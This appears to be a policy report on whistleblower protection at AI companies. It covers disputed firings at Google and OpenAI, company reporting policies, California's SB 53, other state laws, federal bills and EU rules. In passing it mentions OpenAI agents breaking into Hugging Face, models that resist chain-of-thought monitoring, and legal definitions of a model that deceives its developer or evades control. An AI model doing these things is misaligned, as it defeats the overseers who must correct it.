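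The list of signatories is evidence of the problem, because all four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development. But supporting a general policy in a large group is far safer than revealing what one's employer has done, particularly when chief executives will soon ask for a similar policy. The 2026 letter therefore does not show that employees have become more willing to report specific dangers.

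### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investment law. According to Wilson and colleagues' summary, the complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements imposed onerous non-disparagement clauses, made employees give up the payments that Congress intended for whistleblowers, and required the company's consent before anyone disclosed confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to disclose such information and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

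The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025. Its allegation about consent was at least as serious as the one about criticism, because an employee can't ask the company for permission to talk to an investigator without revealing the investigation.

The employees had complained to a financial regulator because no law dealt specifically with dangerous AI. Wilson and colleagues report that the complaint also treated broken safety commitments as a possible fraud on investors. By that argument, a company that had made no safety commitments would have none to break, so the employees of the least careful company would have the weakest case.

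### Restrictions that remain in 2026

OpenAI no longer makes vested equity depend on a promise not to criticise the company, and it has published its whistleblowing policy. It also released former employees from their earlier promises, unless those promises were mutual. A researcher who leaves OpenAI today can therefore criticise it with much less financial risk than Kokotajlo took.

AI companies still use confidentiality agreements, and they all need some protection for their trade secrets. But employees may think these agreements forbid more than they do. One insider quoted by Wilson and colleagues knew of no government reporting channel and believed that using one would have broken their agreements with their employer. That belief may well have been wrong, since contracts generally cannot stop people from reporting crimes to the authorities, but it would still have kept the insider silent.

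Wilson and colleagues also found OpenAI's assurances incomplete. The company said it did not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies, which falls short of promising not to punish people who make them, and the statement did not appear to cover disclosures to Congress. Employees also still depend on the company for their unvested shares and, until it goes public, for a chance to sell their vested ones.

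Employees also watch what happens to colleagues. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and the company said the two events were unconnected. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove otherwise, and that the uncertainty itself makes objecting look risky to the people still working there. Morrison and Milliken imagine an employee who dissents and then misses a promotion. This would have the same effect on colleagues whether or not the two events were connected.

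A company could remove some of this uncertainty by giving every employee a single page on their first and last days. On it, the company would list the authorities and directors to whom employees may disclose confidential safety information, and promise that doing so will not affect their shares.

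## What happens to employees who raise concerns?

Some employees who object lose their jobs or responsibilities. It is hard to measure how often this happens because companies usually give another reason, and employees have rarely been able to disprove it. The best-known figures come from research on corporate fraud.

### How common is retaliation?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had brought each one to light. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they were dismissed, quit under pressure, or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

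Dyck and colleagues drew that figure from shareholders' lawsuits against companies with more than $750 million in assets, excluding cases that courts had dismissed or that had settled for small sums. This sample would leave out an employee whose manager listened and fixed the problem, which makes retaliation look more common than it is. It would also leave out an employee whom a company frightened into silence before the fraud came out, which makes retaliation look less common. People who have already lost their jobs also have less reason to stay anonymous. Since employees revealed only about a sixth of the frauds, the 82 per cent refers to a few dozen people at most.

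Surveys include people who reported ordinary misconduct inside the company. The 2021 *Global Business Ethics Survey*, by the American nonprofit Ethics & Compliance Initiative, found that 79 per cent of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44 per cent in 2017. The survey counted cold treatment by a supervisor or colleagues as retaliation, along with demotion and dismissal. Part of the rise probably comes from changes in who reported, what they reported and what they regarded as retaliation, because managers are unlikely to have become nearly twice as prone to retaliate in about three years.

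Both studies also rely on employees' own view of why something happened to them. Neither compares those employees with similar colleagues who kept quiet, some of whom would also have missed promotions or lost their jobs. The figures are good evidence that retaliation is common, but neither measures a researcher's chance of being fired for writing to the head of safety.

### Timnit Gebru at Google

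Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from their training data. Google told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She replied that she would do so if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and what they had objected to, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women in Google's AI research division and their allies, criticising Google's treatment of her and its record on diversity.

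On 2 December 2020 Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation, with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, told staff that she had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored relevant research. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

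Much of this correspondence became public, which makes the case unusually easy to assess. Gebru had offered to discuss a leaving date, so Google had some basis for calling her departure a resignation. But Google alone decided that she would leave at once. In its message to her, it said the reason was her email to colleagues, which it called inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Her internal dissent therefore contributed to the way she left. People still dispute whether the email was legitimate criticism or, as Google saw it, a failure in her duties as a manager.

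Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, then used scripts to search her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. An employee can easily break a real company rule while collecting evidence of retaliation, because most of the useful documents belong to the employer.

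Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* places Gebru's case in a wider pattern in which a company sets up an idealistic team, gradually loses interest in funding it, and reorganises it out of existence after its members speak out. Google put its responsible AI work under a new leader in the week it dismissed Mitchell. It published no detailed account of what either woman had done wrong, although its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for the effect of Gebru's departure.

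### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. The details, which emerged that June, come mostly from Aschenbrenner himself, a limitation thezvi noted at the time in *OpenAI #8*.

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in 2023 he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some of the directors, and the company's human resources staff gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was a main reason it was firing him instead of warning him again.

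The alleged leak involved a different document, about the preparations needed for more capable AI. After checking it for sensitive material, Aschenbrenner had sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he called normal practice at the time. He said that when he asked OpenAI what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. The newspaper also reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The company said it had dealt with that breach and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined.

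The breach suggests that he had good reason to worry about security, but it has little bearing on why he lost his job. The two accounts may overlap. OpenAI may have sincerely believed that he had broken its confidentiality rules, but might have only warned him if he had not already annoyed its leaders. If the conversation went as he described, the company punished him more severely partly because he had warned the board, which is supposed to oversee the people he was criticising. No public document confirms what OpenAI told him.

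### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the head of its product policy team. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. According to the Wall Street Journal, she doubted that the company could keep the material away from teenagers or block content that exploited children.

OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

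Outsiders can check much less here than in Gebru's case. An employer must take a discrimination complaint seriously, whoever it concerns, and has good reason not to publish the complainant's evidence. But keeping the evidence private would also protect a company that had used a weak complaint to remove a troublesome executive. The timing fits both explanations, because she was presumably arguing about adult mode in the same months as any dispute with the colleague.

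OpenAI postponed the feature, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company had shelved it indefinitely. That makes her objection look more reasonable, but it is little help in judging the dismissal, because she could have been right about the product and still have mistreated a colleague.

### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

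A week later the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, described their jobs in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had come from Anthropic to work on whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He had helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and find out why this monitoring worked less well on Astra and related models. Balesni had been a founding member of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, and tested OpenAI's models for misalignment. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. She also coined the term "pacing", which the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development made popular. That letter's signatories included 394 people who worked at OpenAI.

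Korbak's contact with METR is central to the dispute. OpenAI had brought in METR, an independent nonprofit, to examine the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at the company. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 September a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited new reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI "may have limited an independent audit of the incident". Three days later Sam Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. By the end of the month OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, or was about to dismiss him.

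### What OpenAI alleged and how the researchers replied

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, also reported the reasons that Korbak and Wang said they had heard in person. OpenAI told Korbak verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. The head of safety said that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email.

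Other accusations reached the researchers as rumours or through the press, and they answered most of them in the letter.

| Accusation | The researchers' reply |
|---|---|
| They leaked information about less monitorable model designs to The Information, which published an article on 1 September | They were not the source and do not know who was; the article undermined their own work on limiting such designs |
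| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | He followed the policies as they stood, during an investigation for which OpenAI was still writing the rules |
| Balesni shared sensitive material with people outside the company | He checked with his managers, removed sensitive details first, and understood that senior leaders supported the work |
| Wang read an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting; she had asked the IT staff to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |
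| An accusation involving a shared board-level memo | OpenAI never raised it with them, and they believe it rests on a mistake |

The researchers addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to stop developing models in ways that make them harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR.

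OpenAI replied in a public statement on 9 October, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was no more specific. Balesni, however, wrote on X that OpenAI had fired the researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

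In an internal memo, one of OpenAI's research leaders praised the three fired researchers' work, agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC. The company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken or how it protects employees who raise concerns.

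OpenAI is probably right that it did not dismiss the three employees simply for speaking out about safety. All three had posted on X in September, either calling on companies to pace frontier AI development or raising safety concerns. But Altman had backed a slowdown the same month, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July letter without losing their jobs.

The dismissals do seem to be connected to the researchers' safety work. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for communicating with METR, and the spokesperson's phrase implies that sharing information with evaluators was at least part of the alleged misconduct. The disagreement is therefore about whether the researchers broke a clear rule in doing that work.

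OpenAI also gave one explanation for three people who seem to have done different things. Opening an executive's email by accident has little in common with sending technical material to an evaluator, and the company could be right about one employee and wrong about another. Wang's case should be the easiest to check, since IT records would show when she asked for her access to be removed and when she opened the message, and the executive would know how soon she reported it. For Korbak and Balesni, someone would have to compare what they shared with what OpenAI had allowed them to share.

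### The Signal messages

More of the company's suspicions came out later in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

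According to the senator's letter, OpenAI had given information about the Hugging Face incident to both METR and Redwood, so the investigation would have involved some contact with Redwood's staff. But permission to discuss an incident does not cover the design of unreleased models. The researchers said they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They presumably meant without permission, because METR could hardly have investigated the incident without it.

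Disappearing messages can be a sign of concealment or of ordinary caution, since many people use them to limit what a thief or hacker could read on a stolen phone. In this case, the setting mainly removes evidence that either side could have used to show whether the researchers revealed a secret. An employer could reasonably require staff to discuss confidential work only in channels that keep a record. If OpenAI already had such a rule and the researchers knew about it, that would be the strongest point in OpenAI's favour.

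On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, set a deadline of 13 November for answers, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

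The lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers did not defend themselves as whistleblowers. A whistleblower usually admits to revealing something and argues that the danger justified it. Korbak and his colleagues argued that they had been doing their jobs and had revealed nothing they shouldn't have. If the facts support them, their defence is the stronger one, because nobody has to decide whether the danger justified breaking a rule. But if they did pass on something confidential, they have no argument on record that the public needed to know it, which leaves them worse placed than a whistleblower.

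One of the researchers' fears has not come true, since METR is taking part in OpenAI's November pilot of outside assessors. The pilot's rules for conversations with employees may also give staff some of the clarity the researchers asked for. This does not settle whether OpenAI treated the three fairly, because it could have dismissed them unjustly and still kept its agreement with METR, the evaluator they worked with.

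### Why it is hard to prove a motive

A manager can have several reasons for dismissing somebody, and may not be fully aware of all of them. Suppose a researcher criticises a launch and also emails a test report to an outside expert without asking, and the manager dismisses the researcher for the email. The email did break a rule, so the stated reason is true, but the manager might have overlooked it if a more agreeable colleague had sent it. To show retaliation, the researcher has to prove what the manager would have done about the email if the researcher had not criticised the launch.

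When a dismissal follows a public warning, the timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, particularly at a company where many people raise concerns. Suppose half of a company's safety staff have publicly called for caution, and the company then dismisses three safety staff for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three had spoken out is about one in eight. If the company is investigating leaks, it will look mainly at employees who deal with outsiders, who may be more outspoken than the rest. If 80 per cent of them have spoken out, the chance rises to about one in two. These numbers are invented, but they show why the September posts by Korbak, Balesni and Wang prove little about why OpenAI dismissed them.

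Confidentiality makes a fair public argument almost impossible. If a company accuses an employee of leaking a model's design, it cannot publish the evidence without revealing the design, and the employee cannot show that the messages in question were harmless, because publishing them might itself breach confidentiality. Both sides then have to ask the public for trust, and the company usually has more lawyers, a press office and control of the records.

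Safety staff are more exposed to this kind of accusation than most employees because their work requires them to share sensitive information. An outside evaluator investigating an accident has to learn what the models did, which safeguards failed and what the company knew. Balesni's work was even more delicate. He was trying to get several competing companies to agree not to build models that nobody can monitor, and it is hard to discuss such a limit without hinting at what one's own company might build. He said he removed sensitive details from the material he shared, but honest people could disagree about whether he removed enough.

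The rules may also be unclear when employees most need them. The researchers said OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, Korbak could not have looked up the answer to every question METR asked. OpenAI maintains that the policies were clear. Both could be right, since a company can have a clear general rule against disclosing secrets but no clear procedure for an investigation that requires disclosing some.

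A lawsuit can uncover more than a public argument because a court can order the company to hand over internal messages and make managers answer questions under oath. A former engineer at Musk's company xAI sued in June 2026. A complaint contains only one side's untested allegations, and many cases settle before anybody testifies. When a case goes ahead, many internal messages and much testimony can become public, as happened in *Musk v. Altman*.

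### A company's interest in its secrets

AI companies have better reasons than most for controlling information. Someone who steals a powerful model can use it without its safeguards, and even a description of how the company trained it could help a less careful competitor catch up. Safety test results may show how to get past a protection that the company has not yet fixed. Aschenbrenner himself complained that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely.

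Insiders can also pose a real danger. The Free Press Journal reported that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer suspected of bugging an executive meeting room. Nothing connects the three researchers with that case, and an arrest does not prove guilt. But executives who had just learned that somebody might be recording their meetings would take a suspected leak more seriously, whatever they thought of the researchers' views on safety.

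A company also can't let each employee decide which secrets are safe to share, because even a well-meaning researcher may not know that a harmless-looking detail can reveal a secret when combined with public information. That is a good reason to require approval before staff share technical material, but a weaker reason to dismiss someone who had a manager's approval, or who made a small mistake and reported it at once. Dismissing such people would teach their colleagues to hide mistakes, which makes secrets less safe.

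### Telling a pretext from a real breach

An investigator with access to the company's records could look for several kinds of evidence.

| What to examine | Points towards a real breach | Points towards a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| How the investigation began | With a leak or security alert, before anyone knew who was responsible | With the employee's criticism |
| The rule | The company had written and explained it before the conduct | The company wrote or reinterpreted it afterwards |
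| The information shared | It went beyond what the recipient was entitled to see | The recipient already had it or had a right to it |
| Colleagues who did the same thing | They also lost their jobs, whatever their opinions | They kept their jobs |
| The company's explanation | It is specific and stays the same | It is vague or changes |
| The employee's chance to respond | It came before the decision | It came afterwards or not at all |

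The treatment of colleagues is probably the most useful of these, because it comes closest to showing what the company would have done if the employee had not objected. If OpenAI found that 20 other employees had used disappearing messages with outside researchers and dismissed none of them, the messages alone would not explain the three dismissals. Le Roux's remark about Google's paper reviews is evidence of the same kind, though it describes only one researcher's experience. The House members asked whether OpenAI had dismissed other people who raised concerns. They would have learned more by also asking how many employees had shared information in the same way and kept their jobs.

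The public evidence about the October dismissals is mixed. OpenAI's explanation has stayed broadly the same since 1 October, which supports its case, but it has never been specific. The researchers said OpenAI never raised the accusation about the board-level memo with them, which counts against the fairness of the process even if the company had other grounds. Outsiders do not know how the investigation began or which rules the company relied on.

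OpenAI could answer several of these questions without revealing secrets. It could name the policies, say when they took effect, and say whether it had disciplined other employees for the same conduct. To answer the rest, it could show the evidence to a lawyer whom both sides accept and publish the lawyer's conclusion on each researcher separately. The Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies to which the researchers addressed their letter, could commission that review. The lawyer should also speak to the three researchers, because a report based only on the company's files would leave out what their managers had told them they could share.

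## What do company policies and the law protect?

Suppose an engineer at an AI company tests models' hacking abilities in a sealed computing environment and believes a model could break out of it. The engineer's manager disagrees, and the tests continue. Nobody has broken a law and nothing has escaped. Whether the engineer can safely tell anyone else depends on the company's rules, where the engineer works, and how much harm they think an escape would do.

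### What AI companies promise their staff

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. OpenAI distinguishes misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, from "AI Safety Concerns", which include weak safeguards, gaps in testing and breaches of its Preparedness Framework. The engineer's worry is clearly an AI safety concern.

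OpenAI would prefer the engineer to settle the matter in ordinary discussions with colleagues. If that fails, the engineer can go to the Compliance team or exchange messages with it anonymously through the Integrity Line, a reporting service that Compliance manages. Compliance consults experts on the subject and may conclude that the right people have already considered the problem, or it may pass the report to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". The board might therefore never hear about the test environment.

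The engineer would also get a weaker promise of a reply than a colleague who reported fraud. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the employee when the review has ended, and it does not regard the review as a formal investigation. An engineer who thinks a model may escape during next week's tests needs a deadline more than someone reporting expense fraud from last year, even though OpenAI is right that many safety concerns are disagreements between experts rather than accusations.

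AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company and finds that it at least partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI found no right of appeal, which the nuclear regulator's process offers, and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. The new policy fixes two faults that Wilson and colleagues found in OpenAI's earlier assurances. Employees may now report to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate.

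OpenAI makes no such general promise about journalists, and lists media leaks as misconduct. The same list includes "using non-approved communication channels", though the policy does not name the approved ones. OpenAI therefore had some rule on communication channels nine months before it dismissed three researchers in October 2026.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, Anthropic deals with other misconduct under unpublished policies. Staff can report anonymously through an outside service, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is awkward if the complaint is about the officer, who also helps decide on releases. At Anthropic, the engineer would have to argue that the test environment breached the scaling policy, because the published procedure does not cover dangers that the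 policy allows.

The table below draws mainly on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute rates AI companies. The 2025 scores come from the previous edition, *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | Published rules | Who receives a safety report | Can it be anonymous? | Does the board see it? | Policy score out of 10, 2025 and 2026 |
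|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its scaling policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Unclear | 4.7, then 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | Several channels | Unclear | Unclear | 4.9, then 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | Compliance team | Yes | If Compliance passes it on | 4.8, then 5.4 |
| Meta | General code of conduct; AI rules in preparation | Planned: an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | Planned | Not part of the announced plan | 2.2, then 4.7 |
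| xAI | None | A designated person, not publicly named | Unclear | Unclear | 1.0, then 1.0 |

The institute scores each policy on 29 criteria, such as whether it protects former employees and whether investigators are independent. It gives no marks where it has no information, but it accepts companies' own survey answers, so Google DeepMind can score 5.6 without a public policy.

Small differences between the scores mean little. For example, the institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, which the company's policy explicitly offers. Full marks there would raise OpenAI's average by about a quarter of a point and put it level with Anthropic. The shared failures are more informative. No company scored any points for measuring how well its reporting system works, or for checking for a full year whether people who reported had suffered retaliation. Microsoft, Volkswagen and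 Siemens publish yearly figures on the reports they receive, so AI companies could too.

A company can also have a good policy and still treat its critics harshly. Meta's score more than doubled between the two editions, but the Future of Life Institute notes that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

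*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The median for governance, which includes risk culture, audits and board oversight, was 20 per cent. A company that copied the best governance commitment on each point from its competitors would have scored 75 per cent, so impossible standards alone do not explain the low scores.

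These scores measure what companies had written down, not how they behaved. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. With wording this vague, an employee could hardly show that a company had broken its promise.

Even a clear promise may not help in court. American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that a company policy does not create an enforceable right unless it explicitly does so. AIWI also cites research that people who reported internally account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. An engineer who uses the company's preferred channel may therefore still need a lawyer. The figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, because most people try their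 own company first.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with extra duties for those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, explains how the act extends the state's older whistleblower law.

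Any employee in California can report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. Since SB 53, this includes cases where a large developer fails to follow its published safety framework or makes a materially misleading statement about the risks of its models. If the engineer's company had promised in its framework to test dangerous models only in secure environments, the engineer could report a breach of that promise, and the law would protect the engineer even if the report was an honest and reasonable mistake.

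If the company has broken no promise, the engineer must be a "covered employee", which the statute defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harmful theft of a model, injury from loss of control over it, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Somebody who tests hacking abilities should qualify, but a product manager who hears about the problem over lunch probably would not. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team, and the courts may have to decide.

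The danger must also be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces the definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
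- evade the control of its developer or user

The engineer's fear fits the last two items, but the damage might be too small to qualify. A break-in at one software company could cost $50 million and injure nobody, so SB 53 would not protect a warning about it unless somebody had broken a law. If the engineer reasonably believed that the model might go on to disable hospitals, the law would probably protect the warning.

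The threshold can produce odd results because it depends on the size of the harm, while the risk need only be "foreseeable and material". A near-certain loss of $900 million falls outside the definition, but a 5 per cent chance of a $2 billion loss may fall inside it, although the expected loss is only $100 million. Few employees could estimate damage precisely enough to know whether the definition covered their concern.

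If the danger qualifies, the engineer may tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The law does not protect a warning to the press. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress, so OpenAI's policy is broader than the law on this point.

According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. Every quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. By law, then, OpenAI's directors should hear about a covered employee's report even if Compliance thinks it isn't worth passing on, which answers one complaint about the company's policy.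 AIWI found neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly reports in that policy, though OpenAI may provide them anyway.

An employee can use the internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for the belief. An engineer with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could use the channel as the law intends and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them. LawAI also points out that the law does not forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

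The strongest part of SB 53 is its rule on proof. An employee only has to show that their protected report probably contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. For example, if the company said it fired a researcher over an unauthorised email, it would have to show that it would have fired them for the email alone, even without the report.

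A court can also order a company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would make other employees afraid to speak up. An employee who wins may recover legal fees. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The employee's lawsuit is therefore the only serious deterrent.

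Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the narrow definition of a covered employee, and adds that the law lacks a proper set of remedies. That last complaint seems too harsh, given the rule on proof and the older remedies still available. The objection to eligibility is much stronger, because the law leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, and employees outside safety work who may notice a danger first.

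It is also unclear what California would do with the engineer's report. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The engineer could therefore keep their job and still fail to stop the tests.

### New York and Illinois

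The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with frontier AI laws. Illinois gives covered employees much the same protection as California, including the anonymous channel and monthly updates. In New York, an older law that applies to every industry is more useful to the engineer.

New York law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that the protection covers contractors as well as employees, and that significant harm to even one person can be enough. An engineer in New York could therefore tell a supervisor or a public body that an escaped model might disrupt a single hospital. The engineer would have weaker protection if the likely harm was only financial, such as theft from another company's servers, because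 that is not obviously a danger to health or safety.

### Three federal proposals

No general federal law protects private-sector employees who warn of a danger. Congress has passed laws protecting people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, but the engineer's report would fall outside most of them. The engineer could still contact a federal agency, but if their employer found out and dismissed them, they might have no remedy unless they worked in a state with broader protection.

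Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, MeriTalk reported. The bill would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety. The national security clause would help the engineer, since a model that can break into computer networks may threaten national security even if it injures nobody. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the bill would cover reports made inside or outside the company, require only a reasonable belief, and stop employers from using contracts signed before a dispute to force it into private arbitration.

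The bill has plenty of outside support but has made little progress. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee in favour of it. In June 2026, the latest action listed on wtfvote.us's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) was still the bill's referral to that committee on the day it was introduced.

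That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment stronger than the original because it also covers contractors. They are more cautious about the third proposal, the Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft AI bill that includes its own whistleblower protections.

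None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three broader bills that would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The engineer could then show the test environment to an official with the expertise to judge it, but would still need protection from retaliation for doing so.

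### The European Union

In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can use it anonymously and exchange messages with the office. The EU's Whistleblower Directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Before then, the directive protected people who reported a breach only if the report also concerned another area of law it covered, such as product safety.

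The Directive protects more people than SB 53. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy lists job applicants, former employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and people who help someone make a report. According to the appendix, the Directive may also protect a warning to the press or the public if the authorities have failed to act in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would expose the person to retaliation or lead to the destruction of evidence.

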